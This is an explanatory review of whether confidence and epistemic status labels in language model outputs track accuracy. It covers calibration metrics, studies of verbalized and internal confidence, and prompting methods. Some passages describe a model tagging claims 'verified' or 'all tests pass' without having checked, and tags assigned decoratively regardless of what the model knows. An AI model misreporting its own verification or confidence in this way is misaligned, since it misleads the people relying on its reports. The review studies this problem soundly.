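# Do epistemic status labels in AI model outputs track actual reliability?

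## What reliability labels claim and how they are tested

An epistemic status label is any mark attached to a claim that shows how far, or on what basis, readers should rely on it. Large language models produce these labels constantly. A model may write "90% confident" or "likely" next to an answer, cite a source for it, or end a coding task with "all tests pass". Readers can seldom check everything, so they use the labels to decide what to check. This helps only if claims with stronger labels are right more often than claims with weaker ones. Researchers can test this in several ways, and the appropriate test depends on what the label means.

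Take an invented case. A company's nightly data export has stopped working, and an engineer asks a model with access to the server to find out why. The model answers:

> The nightly export fails because the report server's disk is full. *[verified]* The disk began to fill on Tuesday, when someone switched logging to debug level. *[inferred]* Nobody needs the logs from before October. *[assumed]*

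The engineer now has to decide whether to delete the old logs, so it matters what the tags mean.

A model that tags a sentence "verified" is claiming to have checked it. If the sentence blames a failed export on a full disk, the session log should contain a command that read the disk usage and an output of 100%, both from before the model wrote its answer. If the log contains no such command, the tag is false even if the disk is full. A reading of 100% confirms that the disk is full, but not that this caused the failure. To check the cause, the model would have had to find an out-of-space error in the export's own log, or free some space and run the export again. A reader will probably take the tag to cover the whole sentence, including the cause.

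Labeling a statement "inferred" means that the model reasoned to it from premises, such as a log file that grew quickly from Tuesday on and a settings file that someone changed the same day. Labeling it "assumed" means only that the model took it for granted without evidence. If a model labels "Nobody needs the September logs" as assumed and the finance department does need them, the statement is false but the label is still accurate.

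### Degree, basis and process labels

None of these tags gives a probability, though most readers will infer one from them. It helps to distinguish three kinds of label. A *degree label* states how probable a claim is, in a number or a word ("80%", "likely"). A *basis label* states where the claim comes from ("quoted from the source", "inferred", "assumed"). A *process label* states what the model or its software did to check the claim ("verified", "tests pass").

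A process label, such as "all tests passed", can be checked against a log, and a single case is enough to catch a false one. The answer can still be wrong when the label is true, for example when code has a bug that no test covers. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a format for records of AI answers in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, and they point out that a record can be complete, signed and independently checkable while the answer it describes is wrong.

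Degree labels are different because a single claim almost never shows whether the label is accurate. If a model puts 80% on a claim that turns out false, the label may still have been good, since one in five such claims should be false. Checking the label requires many claims rated 80%, about 80% of which should be true.

Basis labels can be accurate even when the claim is false, as with the September logs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a proposal for catching false statements by AI agents, shows how one might test these labels. It sorts each factual claim by its source, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, and gives each category its own check. For a claim taken directly from a tool's output, the software looks at the receipt for that tool call. For an inference, it checks that the premises exist; for a cited source, that the agent fetched the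 source; and for a claim that something is absent, that the tool returned nothing. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" counts as an inference because Alice's emails imply the worry without stating it. The check can confirm that the emails exist, but not that Alice is worried. The scheme also ranks its categories from highest to lowest confidence. This ranking is a claim about degree, which only a count of right and wrong claims in each category could support.

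Ordinary chatbot answers mix checkable evidence, such as links, with wording that merely invokes studies or evidence and with expressions of confidence or doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinize real conversations with chatbots, codes the three separately. Its coding scheme includes a caution about each one. For example, a link may not support the claim beside it, and confident wording does not establish that a claim is correct.

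Some languages build basis labels into their grammar, as markers called evidentials. *Evidentials* (Aikhenvald, 2015) describes languages in which speakers must always mark whether they saw an event, heard it, inferred it or learned of it from someone else. Tariana, spoken in northern Brazil, has separate markers for "inferred" (from visible traces) and "assumed" (from reasoning or common sense), according to *Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023). Linguists have described evidentials for more than a quarter of the world's languages. According to Aikhenvald, evidentials have no direct connection with truth or reliability, and a speaker can lie by picking the wrong one.

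Writers on some internet forums open their essays with an "epistemic status" note. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists examples including "Pretty confident" (degree), a year's work in a junior consulting role (basis), and about five hours spent on a work test (roughly, process). It also warns that such a note may give writers false confidence that they have caveated their essay enough.

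### A hundred tagged claims

Suppose someone collects 100 claims that a model has tagged in this way and checks every one of them.

| Tag | Claims | Right | Wrong | Share right | What readers take the tag to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verified | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 95% |
| inferred | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 75% |
| assumed | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 50% |
| All | 100 | 82 | 18 | 82% | |

The tags are informative, since the share of correct claims falls from 90% under the best tag to 80% and then 40% under the other two. But six of the 18 errors, a third, carry the best tag. Whether the labels are good depends on which of two properties one asks about.

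*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims at that confidence that are right. Labels are perfectly calibrated if, for every level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the claims at that level are right. Words have no calibration until someone translates them into numbers, which is why the table needs its last column. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of claims, weighted by group size:

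$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of claims in group $k$, $N$ the total number of claims, $\text{acc}_k$ the share of claims in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_k$ the group's average confidence. For the table this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055, so a reader is off by 5.5 percentage points on average. The formula treats too much trust, as with "verified" and "assumed", the same as too little, as with "inferred".

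The number of claims also matters. Four right out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%, using a standard 95% interval, so the gap under "assumed" could easily be due to chance. When confidence is given in percentages, the researcher also has to choose how to group them, and that choice can change the result considerably. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same confidence signal had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 groups and 0.034 with ten.

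*Discrimination* is how well the labels separate right claims from wrong ones, whatever their numerical values. The common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim carries a stronger label than a randomly chosen wrong one. With only three tags there will be many ties, and the convention, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives it, is to count each tie as half:

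$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the label strength of a right claim and $s^{-}$ that of a wrong one. The example has 82 × 18 = 1,476 pairs of a right and a wrong claim. In 792 of them the right claim has the stronger tag, and 492 are ties, so AUROC is (792 + 246) / 1,476, or about 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC uses only the ranking, so it would not change if readers took the tags to mean 60%, 50% and 40%, but ECE would get much worse.

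An AUROC of 0.70, or even 0.85, may be of limited use to somebody who needs very few errors. With the tags here, which score 0.70, a reader who accepts only the verified claims cuts the error rate from 18% to 10% but loses 28 of the 82 right claims, and the tags offer no way to get below 10%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) finds that published AUROC values for models' confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding the less confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% discards 52% of the right ones. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls under 5% only at 0.95 or above.

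### Why good calibration can be worthless

Calibration without discrimination is easy to produce. If the tags on the 100 claims were all replaced with "82% confident", the claims would form a single group whose confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE would be zero. AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. The reader would learn the overall error rate but nothing about which claims are wrong.

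In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three openly available models and found that stated confidence clustered at a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Such labels are close to a constant, and if that constant is near the model's accuracy on a benchmark, the ECE will look excellent.

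The *Brier score* is harder to fool. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, counted as 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Nobody can improve the score they expect by stating a number other than their honest estimate, which is also why some developers use it as a reward in training. It splits into three parts:

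$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\text{acc}_k-\text{conf}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\text{acc}_k-\overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is calibration error computed with squares instead of absolute values. Resolution measures how far accuracy under each label departs from the overall accuracy $\overline{\text{acc}}$, so it is higher when the labels separate more accurate claims from less accurate ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. For the tagged claims, the sum is 0.003 − 0.022 + 0.148 = 0.129. Labeling every claim 82% gives 0 − 0 + 0.148 = 0.148, which is worse despite perfect calibration.

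The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how ECE can mislead. They gave five small open models factual and mathematical questions and compared two signals. One was the confidence a model expressed by choosing among labels such as "certain" and "mostly guessing", which they converted into calibrated probabilities. The other was the agreement among ten answers sampled from the model. On the 842 questions where the signals could be compared directly, the models were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%. These models have at most 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current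 commercial ones, so the figures may not carry over, but ECE can mislead in this way whatever the model's size.

The Brier score has its own weakness when used to compare models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) points out that higher accuracy improves the score even when the confidence behavior is identical. Its example is a model that always states the same confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, which gives a score of $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. If such a model always states 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% improves its score from 0.33 to 0.17. A newer model that has only become more knowledgeable can therefore seem more self-aware.

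Now suppose the model assigns the tags in the same proportions as before, but without regard to what it knows or did. Out of 1,000 claims, 600 are tagged "verified" (492 right), 300 "inferred" (246 right) and 100 "assumed" (82 right), so 82% are right under each tag. Nobody could tell these answers from the earlier ones just by reading them.

| Labels and how readers take them | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Share of errors under "verified" |
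|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative tags, read as 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.055 | 0.129 | 0.70 | 33% |
| No tags, every claim read as 82% | 0 | 0.148 | 0.50 | none |
| Decorative tags, read as 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.131 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 60% |

A reader who believes decorative tags ends up worse off than one who sees no tags. If the reader realizes the tags are decorative and takes every one to mean 82%, they are back in the middle row, with an ECE of zero. Discrimination is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a model's labels track reliability. Once the labels discriminate at all, calibration matters because it determines whether a reader acts on them at the right threshold.

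Developers mostly don't publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports cover dozens of benchmarks, but none of them includes a calibration result. The review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. Because developers publish so little, most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who often work with smaller open models.

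### Accuracy and internal confidence

Other research compares labels with the model's *internal confidence* rather than with the facts. Internal confidence is the certainty that researchers measure from the model's probabilities, hidden states or repeated answers, while *verbalized confidence* is what the model writes. If the engineer asked the model about the export ten times and it blamed the disk every time, its internal confidence would be high, and "I'm certain" would report it faithfully. If the real cause was an expired password, the model would be wrong even though its label was faithful.

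*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* gives the usual measure of this faithfulness. For a response with $L$ sentences it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

where $\text{dec}(s_l)$ is how decisive sentence $s_l$ sounds to a human reader and $\text{conf}(s_l)$ is the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a score of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0.5 is what one gets if wording and confidence are unrelated. The truth of the sentences appears nowhere in the formula.

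Yona and colleagues argue that faithful labels, which reflect a model's internal confidence, are the more realistic target. A model may be unable to tell which of its firm beliefs are false, but it already has an internal signal of how firm they are and only needs to express it in the text. They accept that some confident errors will remain and call them "honest mistakes". They seem right about feasibility, but the engineer wants to know about the disk, and a faithful label helps with that only to the extent that internal confidence tracks accuracy.

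A model's internal confidence often tracks its accuracy poorly on hard questions. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated internal confidence in three ways: from hidden states combined with token probabilities, from token probabilities alone, and from whether ten resampled continuations agreed with each step of the model's reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time, while the three estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the estimates apply to reasoning steps, not final answers.

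The estimates also disagree with each other. On mathematics problems, token probabilities gave the highest of the three figures for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but they gave the lowest for QwQ-32B on the exam. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose to scale the token-probability measure, which has no natural upper limit. They divide it by eight and clip it to fit the scale. A finding that a label "matches what the model believes" should therefore name the estimator used.

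### The views in dispute

Some researchers think that models can report their own reliability, at least with suitable prompting or training. They would expect the labels a model assigns to its own claims to resemble the informative tags in the example. Others think stated confidence is largely a stylistic habit unrelated to accuracy, and would expect the labels to be mostly decorative. Yona and colleagues take a position between these two. They think models have a usable internal signal but currently express it badly, and may never be able to separate all their errors from what they know.

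A third camp would have other software, rather than the model, compute record-based labels from logs, tool outputs and sources, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond the model's words. It proves, under explicit formal assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only the output text and can check only a limited share of it cannot verify whether the model is being honest about what it knows. It proposes exporting token probabilities along with the text, rather than a log of what the model did. A log can show whether the model read the disk usage, but it is less help in checking a label such as "likely".

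Another view is that any label, whoever assigns it, works only if its meaning is fixed and someone checks how often it proves right, as intelligence agencies have tried to do with the probability words in their reports. On this view, the weakness in the example is that the column for what readers take each tag to mean was filled in by assumption. These positions overlap, and one could consistently use logs to decide what counts as "verified" and a scored model to supply the percentages. Their supporters disagree about how much a reader should rely on a label that a model has written about its own work when the reader has no other evidence.

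## The view that models can report their own reliability

A model can report its own reliability only if it has information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and expresses that information in a form readers can use. There is good evidence that models have such information, but how much of it they express depends heavily on how they are asked.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2023

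Early work on calibration mostly used the probabilities a model assigns to tokens (words or word fragments). These measure how likely a particular wording is, so a true claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried to get a model to state its confidence in words instead. They measured how often the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was right on each of many types of arithmetic question. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's success rate on that type of question as the confidence to state.

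The test used other questions, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 was right far more often on these (a median of 65%, against 21% in training), so repeating the confidence levels from training would have failed. Its stated confidence got a better Brier score (0.22) than a constant guess (0.34) or the answer's token probability (0.37). But on multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than a constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probability did better than both (0.104). The results showed that a model could learn to state a confidence that carried over, at least partly, to new kinds of question.

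In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked models to judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer", and asked whether this was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. It is still a token probability, but it applies to a judgment about the answer, and the model doesn't state its confidence in the text. P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples, but clustered near 50% without them.

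Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. After training only on trivia, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.61 on story completion. It was often badly calibrated on new tasks. To test whether such models had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. The models predicted their own successes somewhat better than each other's. Predictions based only on general difficulty would still help a reader decide what to double-check.

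The training that makes chat models helpful tends to distort their token probabilities, and developers often don't release those probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one to estimate the model's own probability. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Verbalized confidence often had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the sampled probabilities. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 with verbalized confidence and 0.078 with sampled probabilities.

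### Eighty models compared

Those studies each covered a handful of models. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. In a single prompt, they asked the model for a short analysis, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording wherever it was unsure. They took three signals from each reply: the average token probability, the stated number, and a score for how confident the wording sounded. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the wording after the researchers removed the number.

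| Model | Share right | ECE: token / number / hedging | AUROC: token / number / hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.579 / 0.663 / 0.356 | 0.570 / 0.526 / 0.763 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.149 / 0.228 / 0.218 | 0.688 / 0.689 / 0.705 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Grok-3 | 77% | 0.164 / 0.081 / 0.097 | 0.703 / 0.790 / 0.774 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92% | 0.219 / 0.075 / 0.064 | 0.640 / 0.578 / 0.601 |

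Hedging words were the best calibrated on average, with an ECE about 10% lower than the runner-up's. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE and the accuracy gives the average confidence. For the six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that sum stays between about 0.90 and 0.93, while accuracy climbs from 25% to 70%. On this reading, the larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, while average confidence stayed at about 90%. The sum also barely changes when Qwen3-8B switches to its reasoning mode, which cuts the ECE of its stated numbers from 0.320 to 0.073 and raises its accuracy from 59% to 84%.

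The results for discrimination are more favorable to the view, because higher accuracy alone does not raise AUROC. The smallest Qwen3 model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.526, close to guessing, while the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters scored about 0.69 to 0.71. Most of the strongest models in the study scored between 0.72 and 0.80.

Hedging words again did better than stated numbers on average, by roughly 10%, but part of this lead is an artifact. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judging model scored their garbled replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, which is how Qwen3-0.6B got 0.763 for hedging. Among models that answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, stated numbers and hedging words separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses on average because they could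 not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

Calibration and discrimination were nearly uncorrelated for hedging words. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, has one of the better calibration scores (ECE) in the table but poor discrimination (AUROC).

Tao and colleagues also sampled ten more answers per question from the Qwen3 models and measured how often these agreed with the original answer. For Qwen3-32B, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, while the model's stated number had an AUROC of 0.689 and an ECE of 0.228. The model evidently has more information about its errors than a single stated number conveys.

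### Newer models

Stated confidence has improved since then, at least in the best models. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.2 averaged an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08 across three benchmarks. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. Stating 76% every time would have scored 0.182, so its confidence was informative about individual answers. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy. A human tester still had the lowest ECE on the benchmark.

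*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports results on a harder task, naming the author of a text, which models usually cannot do. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time and stated 13.9% confidence on average. It stated at least 25% confidence in 16% of its answers, and 52% of those were right, compared with about 3% of the rest. The more confident answers therefore included about three quarters of the correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time.

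There is also some evidence that newer models act more consistently with the confidence they state. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this for flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they judged whether a text was faithful to its source.

Good calibration in one setting does not guarantee it in another, even for strong models. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The gap was much larger for predictions about research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and settled about 10%. Choosing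 problems this way favors those whose difficulty the model underestimates, which probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

### How to ask

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends largely on how the user asks for it. For example, the engineer with the failed export might ask the model for the probability that a full disk caused the failure.

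The engineer could ask for the number together with the answer or in a follow-up message. Tian and colleagues tried both with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and got an ECE of 0.068 with a single reply and 0.131 with a follow-up. They also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". For GPT-4 on SciQ, ECE was 0.148 when they converted the phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used how often GPT-4 had been right with each phrase on other questions. The phrases therefore contained usable information about accuracy, but ordinary readers would have misread them.

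The rating scale also affects how informative a model's confidence ratings are. Dai and Wang found that on the usual scale of 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100. They then tried other scales and measured how much of the information available from the task itself the ratings captured, with 1 meaning all of it. Every model did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale of 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help either, because the models kept giving numbers near the top.

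Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, has a larger effect on calibration. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. Tian and colleagues took the most probable candidate as the model's answer and got these values of ECE:

| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
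| GPT-3.5, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

On SciQ, asking for a number barely helped, and most of the improvement came from listing alternatives. Listing alternatives improved calibration more than ranking. GPT-4's score on SciQ fell from 0.843 with one guess to 0.815 with four on a measure of how accurate the answers are when only the most confident are kept.

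A model that sees all the candidates together can make its probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, therefore ask about each candidate separately. Their reason is that models tend to accept whatever claim a prompt puts in front of them when they know little about the subject. A model that knows nothing of a certain actor might give 60% to his having been born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. The method has four steps:

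1. The model gives an answer.
2. It generates plausible alternatives, or distractors.
3. It rates each one in a separate prompt.
4. The software divides the answer's confidence by the total:

$$\tilde f(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\,f(c)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the answer, $f(c)$ is the confidence in a distractor, and $w(c)$ is a weight that shrinks when a distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. A small separate model sets the weights. If the engineer's model gave 80% to the full disk, 70% to an expired password and 50% to a network fault, and these explanations were distinct and mutually exclusive, the confidence in the full disk would drop to 0.8 / 2.0, or 40%.

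The full method, DINCO, averages this figure with the agreement among repeated answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for leading models.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE / AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that its answer is correct | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 |
| Divided by total over distractors | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 |
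| DINCO | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| DINCO, using only written output | not tested | 0.161 / 0.605 |

For Qwen3-8B, DINCO with ten calls to the model was better calibrated than agreement among 100 sampled answers.

The last row matters most for ordinary users because the other rows use token probabilities, which chat users cannot see. With only the numbers GPT-4.1 wrote, the method still gave much better calibration than in the first row, but its AUROC was not far above guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the same text-only test, with an AUROC of 0.697.

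### Where the stated number comes from

If a model internally assesses its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, its stated confidence is less likely to be only a habit of style. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such an assessment in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They focused on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so its internal state at the line break cannot depend on that request.

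The researchers first shifted the model's internal state at the line break in the direction typical of high or low confidence, and the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same shift one token later had no effect. They then copied the state from a question where the model had been unsure into one where it had been confident. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Finally, they blocked the flow of information between positions. Blocking it from the question and answer to the confidence rating had no more effect than a control. In a short version of the prompt, blocking it from the line break to the rating changed the rating in up to about 21% of cases. The model appears to form an assessment as it finishes answering, store it, and retrieve it when asked.

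The assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures built from those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

None of this means that the assessment is accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on the trivia questions, slightly lower than the 0.75 for the average token probability of the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the same model's internal state on multiple-choice questions, just before it committed to an option. That state predicted both the model's stated confidence and its token-based confidence, each partly independently of the other, but it predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The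 experiments are therefore strong evidence that stated confidence reflects something inside the model, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable.

### How far the results depend on the protocol

Much of the early case rests on comparisons in which stated confidence outperforms the model's probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that such comparisons can favor either measure. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness verdict fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts.

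Token probability measured after a bare question had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. When it was measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability, its average AUROC was 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, which changed the comparison on ECE. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and it also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

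This weakens any general claim that stated confidence is better than token probabilities. Tian and colleagues' result is less affected because they compared against agreement among samples, but that was also only one of several possible baselines. Tao and colleagues read token probabilities after a prompt that asked for confidence, which should have helped the probabilities, but the numbers stated by many strong models still separated right answers from wrong ones better. One possible reason is that Tao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, while Kim and Kang scored only the answer.

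The claim that stated confidence carries information still holds, because it doesn't require stated confidence to outperform another measure. An AUROC of 0.70 from models this small is well above chance, and the figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't involve token probabilities. Those figures depend on the prompt, the scale and the questions, so a threshold such as "check everything below 80%" needs testing under the conditions in which people will use it.

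In another experiment, Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate, either the correct one or another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models gave the correct answer higher confidence in only 32% of pairs, lower confidence in 22%, and equal confidence in 46%. Counting ties as half, they scored 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their confidence seems to reflect how hard a question is more than whether a particular answer to it is right. If that holds for larger models, the engineer could take a low number as a useful warning that the failed export is difficult to diagnose, but it would be less help in deciding whether the cause was the full disk or the expired password.

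## The view that stated confidence is detached from accuracy

Language models learn from text in which people say they are "90% sure" far more often than "37% sure". A model could therefore produce plausible confidence figures without assessing its answers. On this view, "95% confident" is largely an imitation of how people write, and a model is about as likely to write it when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

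In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to professional law. Stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and they suggested that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. On grade-school math problems, the share of correct answers at each confidence level was far below that level.

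Better prompts cut the calibration error considerably, but the models still had trouble separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Methods that used internal information such as token probabilities also had trouble, with an AUROC of only 0.605 in one comparison, against 0.522 for methods that used only the models' output.

### Saturation

Researchers call a model's confidence ratings saturated when nearly all of them are at the top of the scale. The models that Dai and Wang tested in 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, but each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. The models still favored round numbers when Dai and Wang tried unusual scales, such as 0 to 73. A model that estimated its chance of being right and converted that estimate to the scale would not favor round numbers, so this pattern is some of the most direct evidence that habit shapes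 the ratings.

Small models' stated confidence is concentrated even more heavily at the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven open models 524 trivia questions and asked them, in one line, to state a confidence from 0 to 100 after the answer. The models were right 59% to 76% of the time. On average, they stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never went below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

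Saturation alone is enough to push AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose a model only ever states two confidence values, and gives the higher one to a share $h_r$ of its right answers and $h_w$ of its wrong ones. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_r - h_w)$$

If 97% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones get the higher of two confidence ratings, the AUROC is 0.55. The low rating is still a useful warning, because 13% of wrong answers get it, compared with 3% of right ones. But a reader who checks only the low-rated answers will miss 87% of the errors.

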